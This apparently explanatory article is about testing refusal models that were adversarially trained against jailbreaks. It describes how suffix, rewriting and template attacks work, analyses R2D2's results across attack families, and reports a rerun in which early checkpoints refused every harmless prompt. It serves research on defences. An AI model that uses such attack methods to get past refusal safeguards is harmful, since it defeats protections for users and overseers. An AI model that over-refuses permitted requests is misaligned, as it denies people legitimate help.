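# Choosing which attacks to hold out when testing adversarially trained refusal models

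## What is tested, and what does it mean to hold out an attack family?

A refusal model is a language model trained to decline harmful requests, such as requests for malware or help with fraud. People have found many ways to disguise these requests so that the model complies. Developers therefore also train models on disguised requests, a practice called adversarial training, often using a single kind of disguise. The resulting model can decline nearly every new request in that disguise and still comply with requests in another. To find out how robust the model is, testers have to decide which disguises to keep out of training and save for the test.

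### Refusal models and jailbreaks

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the training then favours the kind they preferred, including refusals of dangerous requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks and refusal models, describes the result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. It distinguishes this from defences outside the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs. Testers need to make the same distinction. Mazeika and colleagues could not remove the filters in the commercial interfaces to Claude and Gemini, so their tests could not measure how well those models refused on their own.

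A jailbreak is an input that gets a refusal model to carry out a behaviour it would otherwise decline. A behaviour here is one harmful request in a test set, before any attack alters it. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, formalises a jailbreak attempt in terms of an attacker, a model and a judge. The attacker applies a transformation τ to a harmful request x, and the model M returns an answer, M(τ(x)). A judge J compares the answer with x and returns 1 if the answer fulfils the original intent and 0 if not. The judge does not read τ(x), because the transformed wording may make the intent hard to match.

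### How a test runs

A test needs a list of behaviours, an attack, a model and a judge. The attack turns each behaviour into one or more prompts, the model answers them, and the judge marks the answers. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 400 of them text only and 110 with an image, in categories that range from cybercrime to misinformation. Mazeika and colleagues, who built it, removed or altered requests that many people might make for good reasons. They also fixed the length of answers at 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), because they found that answer length alone could change an attack's measured success by up to 30% under the keyword-matching judges of earlier work.

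The usual result is the attack success rate, or ASR. With n behaviours and at most K answers for each, a common version is:

ASR = (1/n) × (number of behaviours xᵢ for which J(M(τₖ(xᵢ)), xᵢ) = 1 for at least one k ≤ K)

This measure counts behaviours, whereas HarmBench divides successful prompts by all prompts. The two agree only when each behaviour gets one prompt and one answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because readers take it to mean the share of attacks that succeed, while most published figures give the share of goals that an attacker reached at least once.

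The gap between these readings grows with K. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1%, where the chance rises to about 60% over 90 attempts although the attack itself has not improved. The paper also reports an experiment with no attack. Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, gave no harmful answers to 50 plain harmful requests when it answered each once. When it answered each one 100 times, a language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The true figure may be lower, because some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, and judging more answers gives the judge more chances to flag one by mistake. Still, a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

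The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave the attack a score of 96.0%. The score was 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the three target models, 31 of 50 reviewed answers only translated the request back into English.

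Better judges exist. The one that Mazeika and colleagues trained agreed with human labels on 93.2% of answers, against about 70% for a check that mainly looks for refusals. But a good average does not settle the matter when the aim is to compare attack families, because the judge may err more on the answers that one family produces. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average:

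measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. A tester who saw such a gap between a training attack and a held-out attack might report a failure to generalise when the judge caused the whole gap. The remedy is to check the judge against human labels separately for each attack family, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) does for six widely used judges.

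When a test includes several attacks, the union rate is the share of behaviours on which at least one of them succeeds. *MIXAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) reports it as the At Least One Attack Success Rate.

### Four kinds of attack

Attacks require different levels of access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. A black-box attacker sees either the model's scores for possible next tokens or only the finished text.

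| Kind of attack | What it changes in the prompt | Access it needs | Does it use the model's feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attack (GCG, AutoPrompt) | Appends a string of tokens and leaves the request as it was | Usually white-box, on the target or on a stand-in model | Yes, at every step of the search |
| Rewriting attack (PAIR, TAP, PAP) | Rewords the request itself | Finished text only | PAIR and TAP do, PAP does not |
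| Template attack (persona prompts) | Places the request inside a fixed text | Ability to send a prompt | No |
| Live human attack | Anything, often over several turns | Ordinary chat access | Yes, the person reads each reply |

The best-known suffix attack, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), starts from a target string, the opening words of a compliant answer. At each step, it uses gradients to propose single-token replacements in the suffix, tries a batch of them and keeps the one that makes the target string most likely. Nasr and colleagues put a standard run at 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a 20-token suffix. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish.

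Rewriting attacks produce readable text. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model rewrites the request and revises it based on the target's replies. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) does the same along several branches and drops the weak ones. PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts) rewords the request using each persuasion strategy on a list, without using the target's replies.

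In a template attack, the human effort comes earlier. Someone writes a text, often one that assigns the model a persona, and others paste their requests into it. Because the text is fixed, a developer can train on it word for word, whereas a live human attacker can change the wording. Nasr and colleagues tested defences against people by holding an online competition with more than 500 participants, which gives some idea of how much effort this kind of testing takes.

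These four kinds do not cover every attack, and some attacks fit more than one. Translation and ciphers fit none of them well. AutoDAN evolves handwritten jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, so it is part template attack and part automated search. Researchers also classify attacks differently. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses three groups: gradient-based attacks, template-based attacks, and attacks in which a language model writes the prompt. Xu and colleagues use seven types and classify each attack by its dominant mechanism. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 272 papers by Hong, Wu and colleagues, lets one attack carry several labels.

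For a tester, an attack family is a group of attacks that make their prompts in a similar way, so that resisting one tends to mean resisting the others. Whether resistance carries over is an empirical question, and it may not, even within a group that looks natural on paper. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of one model by the same procedure, one on prompts from their own attacker model and one on PAIR prompts. The PAIR-trained copy became much harder to jailbreak with PAIR, but it fell furthest behind the other copy on AutoDAN, PAP and TAP, even though TAP is closely related to PAIR by design.

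### Adversarial training and the training family

The standard mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss, a number that is large when the model gets the answer wrong. E is the average over the data. The inner step searches S, the set of allowed changes, for the change δ that increases the loss most. The outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed images. For images, S might contain every change that alters each pixel's value by at most a small amount.

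If the loss is small for every change in S, then no attack within S can succeed. This guarantee does not cover attacks outside S.

Dékány and colleagues carry the formula over to language models. The changed prompt x̂ now comes from a set N(x), and the loss has three parts: one lowers the probability of the harmful answer, one raises the probability of a refusal, and one preserves ordinary usefulness. What goes into N(x) depends on the attack:

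- For rewriting attacks, N(x) holds the rewordings of x.
- For suffix attacks, it holds x followed by any k tokens.
- For continuous attacks, it holds small shifts of the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. These shifts mostly correspond to no text that a user could type.

The choice of N(x) determines the training family. Even a very large set can leave out other kinds of attack. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a suffix of 20 tokens, the suffix set contains about 10⁹⁰ prompts for a single request, but none of them rewords the request, because they all begin with its original wording.

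A model trained this way can fail because a harmful prompt lies outside the set the inner search covers, or because the search never found the prompt within that set. For images, Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the inner search came close to the true maximum, since it kept reaching similar loss values when they restarted it from 100,000 random points. There is less assurance for text, because the search moves among discrete tokens, and Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models still unreliable. Text also has no agreed limit on which prompts the set should include. Mazeika and colleagues stress that a person trying to jailbreak a chatbot may type anything, whereas an image attacker who changes the picture too much has changed what it shows. They used GCG as the inner search for R2D2, their adversarially trained model, which makes suffix attacks its training family.

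### Five degrees of holding out

Holding something out means keeping it out of training and every decision made during training, then using it in the test. Testers can do this to very different degrees, which the phrase "unseen attacks" does not specify. Suppose a developer trains a model against one suffix attack. Before the training, the suffix attack succeeds on 40 of 50 test behaviours and a rewriting attack succeeds on 34. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

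| Test after training | What differs from training | Successes out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviours | Only the harmful requests | 2 |
| Larger budget | The same attack searches ten times as long | 4 |
| Sibling attack | Another algorithm that also appends a suffix | 5 |
| Other family | A rewriting attack | 30 |
| Adaptive attack | Someone designs an attack against this finished model | 45 |

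A developer who runs only the new-behaviours test accurately reports that attack success fell from 80% to 4%. But the rewriting attack still succeeds against the same model on 60% of behaviours, down from 68%, so the training had almost no effect on that attack. With 50 behaviours, 4% and 60% are 2 and 30 successes, and chance could not explain a difference that large, though it could easily explain one between 2 and 5.

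The new-behaviours test checks whether a model has merely memorised its training requests. HarmBench supports this test with a fixed split of 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and bars developers from tuning on the test behaviours or close equivalents. The test does not show whether the model would recognise a harmful request in any other form.

Testing with a larger budget or a sibling attack stays inside the training family and checks for prompts that the inner search missed during training. AutoPrompt is a sibling of GCG because both optimise a suffix token by token, though they use different rules for choosing candidates.

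The other-family test has a longer history in computer vision. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test suite from attacks that had not been used to train the image models, and found that existing defences gave little protection against them. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) noted that nobody had formally defined "unforeseen attack", and that some earlier work had used the term for any attack absent from training. Under that usage, sibling attacks and rewriting attacks both count as unforeseen, so the invented model could claim either 10% or 60% against unforeseen attacks.

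A clean way to run this test is to leave out one family at a time. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does this with a detector for prompts that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. In each round, the researchers removed one of four attack families from the training data and the validation data (used for tuning), then tested the detector on that family alone. It caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks on average. This result is weak evidence about refusal models, which do a different task, but the same procedure can be used to test them. Developers can easily forget to remove the family from validation. If they pick the best of ten training runs by its score on a rewriting attack, they have trained against rewriting, if only weakly.

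An adaptive attack is one that the attacker redesigns for the particular defence and runs with a large budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains why published attacks are no substitute. They were tuned against older defences, so with default settings they may fail on a new defence for reasons that a competent attacker would quickly fix. A defence must resist published attacks, but doing so is only weak evidence of robustness. Adaptive attacks are not necessarily far from the training family. An adaptive attacker may well use suffixes against a model trained on suffixes, but with a different search objective.

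Whether an attack counts as held out depends on the model under test. PAP is held out for R2D2, but it supplies the training prompts for the MIXAT models. The starting model's earlier training also matters. Meta put its Llama 2 chat models through several rounds of manual red teaming, in which people attacked the models and Meta trained on the results. A researcher who adds suffix training to such a model and then tests it on handwritten templates cannot be sure that the model has never trained on such templates.

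### Two meanings of transfer

The word "transfer" has two uses in this literature. In the first, a prompt transfers if an attacker makes it on one model and it also works on another. In HarmBench, the transfer version of GCG optimises a suffix on four open models at once, from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families, and the testers then send the result to models whose parameters they cannot see. The attack succeeded on 22.0% of behaviours against a 2023 version of GPT-4.

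In the second use, transfer means that a model trained on some attacks also resists attacks that were not in its training. The choice of held-out attacks matters for this claim, and a result about whether prompts transfer between models cannot settle it. Prompts made on another model are a weak test because they may fail only because they fit that other model better.

The CHASE experiments show how much results can differ between transferred prompts and a direct attack. Markasserithodi and colleagues first tested their hardened model on existing PAIR prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, and 0% succeeded. They then ran PAIR directly against the hardened model, so the attacker could revise its prompts based on the model's replies. The model refused only 11% of the prompts on JailbreakBench behaviours, the same share as before the training, and 15% on a second set, up from 8%. Its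 answers became less specific and less convincing, which lowered the harmfulness score by 20% and 28% respectively. The two tests used different judges, which may account for some of the gap. But a reader who saw only the 0% would conclude that the model resists PAIR.

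## How did a model trained on suffix attacks fare against other attacks?

In early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues used a method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense to train a model, R2D2, to resist GCG suffixes. They then attacked it in fifteen ways, eight of which use no optimised suffix. GCG succeeded on 69.5% of behaviours against a comparable model without this training and on 5.5% against R2D2. TAP, which rewords the request, succeeded on 66.5% and 60.8% respectively. R2D2 is small and old, but it remains useful for seeing where this kind of training helps, because few early cases come with results listed attack by attack.

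### The training

Running GCG in full at every training step would have taken too much compute. Optimising one prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, so eight new prompts at each of 500 steps would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours. Another group had avoided this computation by training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, which did not adapt as the model changed, and had reported negative results. Mazeika and colleagues borrowed a shortcut from work on image classifiers. They kept a pool of prompts throughout training and improved a few of them at each step, so most of the search carried over from one step to the next.

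They started from Mistral 7B, a base model, meaning one that has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The pool held 180 test cases. Each one pairs a prompt x, which is a harmful request plus a suffix, with a target string t for GCG to aim at. Each of the 500 iterations went like this:

1. Draw eight test cases at random from the pool.
2. Run five GCG steps on each of them against the current model, changing the suffix to make t more likely.
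3. Compute two losses on the updated cases and a third on ordinary conversations.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the sum of the three losses.

Every 50 iterations they also reset 20% of the pool, or 36 cases, so that the suffixes would stay varied.

To state the losses, let f(t | x) be the probability that the model gives to the text t after the prompt x. GCG looks for a suffix that minimises

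L_GCG = −log f(t | x)

and the training works against it with

L_away = −log(1 − f(t | x))

L_toward = −log f(t_refusal | x)

L_total = L_away + L_toward + L_SFT

The away loss is large when the suffix works. If a suffix has raised the probability of the target string to 0.9, the away loss is 2.3, and the update strongly counteracts that suffix. If the probability is only 0.01, the away loss is about 0.01, and there is little to correct. The toward loss raises the probability of t_refusal, a fixed refusal used for every case. L_SFT is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a set of conversations. Without it, the model could lower the other two losses by refusing everything.

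In the min-max formula from image classification, step 2 is the inner search and step 4 the outer one. The inner search is much shorter than a standard GCG attack, which takes 500 steps on one suffix. Over the whole run, each place in the pool comes up about 22 times (500 × 8 / 180) and gets roughly 110 GCG steps, which the resets split among different suffixes. The whole training run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the GPU time the attacks alone would have taken if GCG had started afresh each time.

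The training applied the away and toward losses only to prompts from this suffix search. It included no persona templates or reworded requests.

### The benchmark

The results for R2D2 come from the 400 text behaviours in HarmBench. Of these, 200 are "standard" behaviours, which are short, self-contained requests. Another 100 are "contextual" behaviours, which pair a request with supporting text, such as a request for a misleading email with a profile of the voter it targets. The last 100 ask for copyrighted text. For standard and contextual behaviours, the judge counts a clear attempt as a success even if the result is faulty, such as code with errors, so that a model doesn't look safe just because it is weak. For copyright behaviours, a program checks whether the protected text appears in the answer, so a low success rate may only mean that the model cannot recall the text.

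HarmBench splits its behaviours into development and test sets with a similar mix of categories. The development set has 40 standard behaviours and 20 each from the contextual, copyright and image groups. HarmBench also has separate judges for development and the final test, because some attacks, including PAIR and TAP, use a judge while they search, and in their original papers the same judge then scored the final result. The development judge was built from a different base model and trained on half of the data. It agreed with human labels on 88.6% of answers, somewhat less often than the final judge.

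The benchmark reserves behaviours and a judge for the final test, but no attacks. Its rules let a developer train on any attack in the suite and then report the score on that same attack. Holding out behaviours would not have revealed how much R2D2's robustness depended on the attack. GCG succeeded on 2.5% of the 80 text behaviours in the development set and 6.3% of the 320 in the test set, while TAP succeeded on 56.3% and 61.9%. Each attack's success rate differs by a few points between the two sets, but the two attacks differ by more than 50 points in both sets.

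### Why Zephyr is the comparison

An attack's success rate after adversarial training means little without a rate from before it. Mistral 7B, the base model, is a poor baseline because it does not follow instructions. Mazeika and colleagues instead used Zephyr 7B, a chat model that other developers had made from Mistral 7B, and they built R2D2's training on Zephyr's code. Zephyr's developers trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful answers.

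The comparison between Zephyr and R2D2 is inexact because Zephyr's supervised stage was followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and R2D2 skipped this second stage. The difference shows on MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, where Zephyr scored 7.34 and R2D2 scored 6.0. Mazeika and colleagues preferred to compare R2D2 with Mistral 7B Instruct, which scored 6.5, and concluded that adversarial training preserved general performance.

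A second difference, which matters more for attack results, is that R2D2's training also taught it to refuse harmful requests in general. Zephyr carried out about 66% of the behaviours when testers asked directly, with no attack, so the fall in attack success from Zephyr to R2D2 reflects both general refusal and resistance to suffixes. Testing a model with the same fine-tuning and plain refusal training, but no GCG, would have separated the two effects.

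### Results by attack

The table gives success rates in per cent on all 400 text behaviours. The relative reduction is the drop from Zephyr's rate, divided by that rate. For GCG, it is (69.5 − 5.5) / 69.5 = 92%. The table also includes Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's chat model of similar size, as a second comparison.

| Attack | Kind | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Relative reduction | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
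| GCG | Suffix, used in training | 69.5 | 5.5 | 92% | 32.5 |
| Human templates | Template | 66.0 | 13.6 | 79% | 0.8 |
| None | Plain request | 65.8 | 14.2 | 78% | 0.8 |
| AutoDAN | Template with automated search | 75.0 | 17.0 | 77% | 0.5 |
| Stochastic few-shot | Prompts written by another model | 62.0 | 43.5 | 30% | 4.3 |
| PAP | Rewriting | 32.9 | 24.3 | 26% | 2.7 |
| PAIR | Rewriting | 58.8 | 48.0 | 18% | 9.3 |
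| TAP | Rewriting | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9% | 9.3 |

Stochastic few-shot shows another language model earlier prompts as examples, favouring those that made the target string more likely, and has it write new ones.

In this test, R2D2 resisted fixed human templates but failed against rewriting attacks. TAP still worked on 243 of 400 behaviours, down from 266. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten. PAIR lost less than a fifth of its success. These rates may be too low, because Mazeika and colleagues saved money by replacing the commercial models that some attacks normally use with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, which they note can weaken the attacks.

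The table omits some results that complicate this pattern. The other six suffix attacks succeeded between 0.0% and 5.5% of the time on R2D2, against more than 60% on Zephyr. Prompts written by a language model did not always work on R2D2. In the zero-shot attack, where the attacking model writes its prompts in one go without feedback, success fell from 60.0% on Zephyr to 7.2% on R2D2. But attacks did not always need feedback from R2D2 to succeed. The testers also ran TAP against GPT-4 and reused the resulting prompts on R2D2, where those prompts succeeded 54.3% of the time, against 69.3% on Zephyr.

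The 13.6% for human templates also needs care because it is an average over templates. HarmBench counts prompts, not behaviours, and this attack inserts each behaviour into a set of templates. Someone who tried every template on a behaviour and kept the best answer would succeed on at least 13.6% of behaviours, and perhaps on many more. The same applies to PAP, which tries five persuasion strategies per behaviour.

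Averaged over the whole set, templates succeeded about as often as plain requests on both Zephyr (66.0% and 65.8%) and R2D2 (13.6% and 14.2%). They did help on Vicuna 7B, another open chat model, where they raised success from 24.3% to 39.0%. From Zephyr to R2D2, success fell by 79% for templates and 78% for plain requests. The simplest reading is that R2D2 learned to refuse the request and an average template did not undo that.

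GCG, which needs full access to the model's parameters and a compute-heavy search, succeeded against R2D2 5.5% of the time, while bare requests with no attack succeeded 14.2% of the time. A developer who tested R2D2 only with GCG, the attack it was trained against, would have underestimated how often it complies with bare requests.

### Standard and contextual behaviours

Most of the successes for plain requests come from one category. Here are R2D2's results again, in per cent, with the 400 behaviours separated.

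| Attack on R2D2 | Standard (200) | Contextual (100) | Copyright (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 48.0 | 7.0 |
| GCG | 0.0 | 21.0 | 1.0 |
| Human templates | 5.2 | 36.2 | 7.8 |
| AutoDAN | 10.5 | 43.0 | 4.0 |
| PAP | 20.7 | 44.2 | 11.6 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 47.0 | 69.0 | 11.0 |
| PAIR | 57.5 | 67.0 | 10.0 |
| TAP | 76.5 | 78.0 | 12.0 |

The contrast between attack families is sharper on standard behaviours than in the combined figures. R2D2 refused 99% of the plain requests and every GCG prompt, but TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% on Zephyr. Because the plain requests almost never worked, nearly all of TAP's success here is due to the attack itself. The templates had a small effect on R2D2, raising success from 1.0% to 5.2%.

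R2D2 showed a different weakness on contextual behaviours, carrying out almost half of them without any attack. A GCG suffix lowered that share to 21%, and a human template lowered it to 36%. R2D2 may have learned to treat the look of an attack as a reason to refuse, although the HarmBench experiments did not test this explanation. A tester who wants to know what an attack adds should always run the plain requests too.

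The copyright column is too noisy to support strong conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues write that adding R2D2 improved robustness uniformly across all attacks. This holds for the combined figures, where all sixteen attack success rates are lower than Zephyr's. But on copyright behaviours alone, TAP's success rate rose from 9.0% to 12.0% and PAP's from 9.6% to 11.6%. The increase for TAP amounts to three behaviours.

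### The comparison with Llama 2

Llama 2 7B Chat was one of the most robust open models of the time, and the Llama 2 chat models had the best results against GCG before R2D2. R2D2 is much more robust than Llama 2 7B Chat against GCG, with an attack success rate of 5.5% compared with 32.5%, but much less robust against TAP, with 60.8% compared with 9.3%.

R2D2 does better than Llama 2 7B on six of the seven suffix attacks and slightly worse on the seventh, PEZ (2.9% to 1.8%). Llama 2 7B does better on all eight of the other attacks and on plain requests. Llama 2's highest attack success rate came from GCG, an automated attack of a sort that Meta's manual red teaming was unlikely to produce. R2D2's highest came from TAP, which was also absent from its training. This symmetry may mean little, because the two models also differ in their base model, training data and much else.

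With results like these, a ranking depends on the mix of attacks in the test. The average over HarmBench's seven suffix attacks is 2.7% for R2D2 and 13.8% for Llama 2 7B. Over the other eight attacks and the plain requests, it is 31.4% and 4.2%. If a test gives the weight w to suffix attacks and 1 − w to everything else, the two scores are:

R2D2: 2.7w + 31.4(1 − w)

Llama 2 7B: 13.8w + 4.2(1 − w)

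R2D2 has the lower score once w is above about 0.71. In HarmBench, w is 7/16, or 0.44, and Llama 2 has the lower average, 8.4% to R2D2's 18.9%. A suite of ten attacks, eight of them suffix attacks, would have ranked R2D2 first. Such a suite might look varied because the eight algorithms came from different research groups, and a reader would need to know how the attacks work to notice the imbalance.

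Mazeika and colleagues rank R2D2 third among all the models by average success rate, behind Llama 2 7B and 13B. By their published rates it is fourth, because Llama 2 70B averages 10.4%. The GCG rates they report for Llama 2 7B and R2D2 also vary slightly, from 31.8% and 5.9% in the text to 32.5% and 5.5% in the results on all behaviours, and 31.9% and 6.3% in the results on test behaviours only. None of these mismatches is large enough to affect the comparison between attack families.

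### What the authors concluded

Mazeika and colleagues concluded from these results that adversarial training can confer broad robustness, since every attack became less successful. But the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, TAP and stochastic few-shot, so they infer that training on several diverse attacks "may be necessary to obtain generalizable robustness". Elsewhere they warn developers against training on a limited set of attacks and hoping that will be enough.

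The second conclusion has better support. "Broad" is a fair description if one counts how many attacks became less successful, but much of that drop occurred because R2D2 refuses plain requests and Zephyr does not. The gain against TAP was small enough to be noise. The experiment gives a reason to try the proposed remedy but no evidence that it works, because Mazeika and colleagues trained on GCG alone.

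The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit where several of the paper's authors worked, released R2D2's weights as *zephyr_7b_r2d2* on 26 February 2024, so anyone can test the model further. The paper appeared at a machine-learning conference that July. Other researchers have since attacked R2D2 with requests rephrased in the past tense, and a 2025 retest compared it with models trained on other attacks.

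### A rerun in 2026

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, repeated the procedure on Mistral 7B and saved the model at several points during training. They used the same pool size, number of GCG steps and resets, but they trained only a set of small added matrices (LoRA) and gave the away and toward losses half the weight they have in the published formula. They also ran the control that the 2024 comparison lacked, a copy with the ordinary fine-tuning and no adversarial losses.

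Lan and colleagues used GCG to make one set of prompts on a single saved model, then replayed it on all the others. For three of the R2D2 versions, they also ran GCG again from scratch. They checked for over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Replayed GCG prompts | Fresh GCG | Fresh AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, step 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
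| R2D2, step 250 | 66.4% | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% |
| R2D2, step 500 | 22.8% | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% |
| Control, step 500 | 7.6% | 57.8% | not run | not run |

At step 50 the model withstood every attack because it refused everything, and it gave no useful answer to any of 60 ordinary requests. As it became more helpful, the attacks began to work again. By step 500, when the original run also ended, fresh GCG succeeded on 61.3% of behaviours, compared with 5.5% for the 2024 model. Even the training attack worked again, and it was now much stronger than AutoDAN, which was never used in training.

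The two results are hard to reconcile completely. LoRA or the lower loss weights may have left the second model less robust to begin with, and Lan and colleagues trained with only one random seed. They ran no rewriting attacks, so the rerun does not test R2D2's weakness to PAIR and TAP. It does raise the possibility that the 5.5% partly reflects a tendency to refuse harmless requests too, since Mazeika and colleagues did not report how often R2D2 does so. R2D2's MT-Bench score of 6.0 rules out a model that refuses everything, as the rerun's did at step 50, but MT-Bench tests ordinary conversation and would not detect refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

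## What does a test inside the training family show?

R2D2's near-zero GCG rate was measured with the same attack used to train it, so a natural next step is to make that attack harder. A tester can stay within suffix attacks and use new requests, search for longer, switch to another algorithm, lengthen the suffix or move the string elsewhere in the prompt. Some of these changes are much more informative than others.

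### New requests

New requests make the smallest difference. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, optimised suffixes on 25 harmful requests and then attached them to other requests. On four models aligned by supervised fine-tuning alone, the suffixes worked even better on 25 unseen requests from the same list than on the original 25. They also worked on requests from other benchmarks about different topics, such as hate speech.

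In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied why suffixes carry over from one request to another, using 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would carry over. How far the suffix pushed the model's activations away from the "refusal direction", the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, was a better predictor. If a suffix acts in much the same way on every request, a model that resists suffixes on its training requests should usually resist them on new ones too.

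### A longer search

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested larger budgets by adversarially training open models from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion. The models were classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and picking the more harmless of two conversations. An attack succeeded if the model labelled an example correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, which avoids the problem of unreliable judges. Because the models classified text rather than refusing requests, the results apply to refusal models only by analogy. Howe and colleagues did no adversarial training for the one generative task, answering harmful questions.

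Each training round ran GCG against the current model on 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. The search grew from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 in the last, because attacks of a fixed strength soon rarely succeeded. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. The models also stayed robust when the test attack ran for 128 steps, twice the training maximum.

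That is still only a doubling. Success kept rising smoothly with the attacker's compute, even against the trained models. Howe and colleagues describe the relation with a straight line:

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log₁₀ κ + b

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the compute spent on the attack, and a and b are fitted to each model. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time at the tested budget. With ten times the compute, the line predicts a success rate of about 17% if a = 1 and about 6% if a = 0.5. (These slopes are invented for illustration.) A test at one budget can't determine the slope, so testers need several budgets to predict how well attackers with more compute would do. For every model size in the study, an attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's training compute with less than a doubling of attack compute.

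Larger models were not reliably more robust before adversarial training. On film reviews, GCG succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time, but on spam it did better against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one with 124 million. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach the same robustness. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the Pythia data and estimated that the compute needed to push attack success below 10% grows as the 0.60 power of model size, so a model ten times larger would need about four times as much.

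Increasing model size may also help against only some kinds of attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5 chat models that had no extra adversarial training. GCG's success rate fell from 99% on the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 73% on the 7-billion-parameter model, but the rate for a set of mostly template-based prompts fell only from 99% to 94%.

### Another suffix algorithm

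BEAST, an attack in the same family as GCG, builds a suffix one token at a time without using gradients, keeping the most promising partial suffixes. In the Howe experiments, models of all sizes trained on GCG also resisted BEAST, roughly in proportion to their resistance to GCG. But Howe and colleagues ran BEAST with smaller settings than its designers used, which made it faster and weaker. Testing with a weakened attack from the same family is informative only if the attack worked well on the models before adversarial training.

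The reverse experiment, training on a weak attack and testing on a strong one, went worse. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on suffixes of ten random tokens and tested them with GCG. GCG's success rate against the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and the larger models improved less. They suspect that small models rely on simple cues, so seeing many examples with unexpected suffixes is enough to help them, while larger models need to train on more sophisticated attacks. They did not check this by examining what the models had learned. GCG's success rate against the small models also started near 100%, so those models had more room to improve.

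### Longer suffixes

GCG needs more memory and time to optimise a longer suffix, so developers would like to train on short ones. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that to resist suffixes of length M, a developer needs training suffixes whose length grows only as √M. If attackers made their suffixes four times longer, the developer would only have to double the training length.

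The theoretical part is a bound on a model's error under the worst suffix of length M_test, after training against suffixes of length M_train:

error ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² × M_test² / M_train⁴)

N is the number of clean examples in the prompt and d is the number of features in each example. The last term contains the fourth power of √M_test / M_train, which is where the square root comes from. The proof relies on assumptions that are far from a chatbot:

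- The model is a single layer of linear attention with a special starting point, trained by an idealised form of gradient descent for unlimited time.
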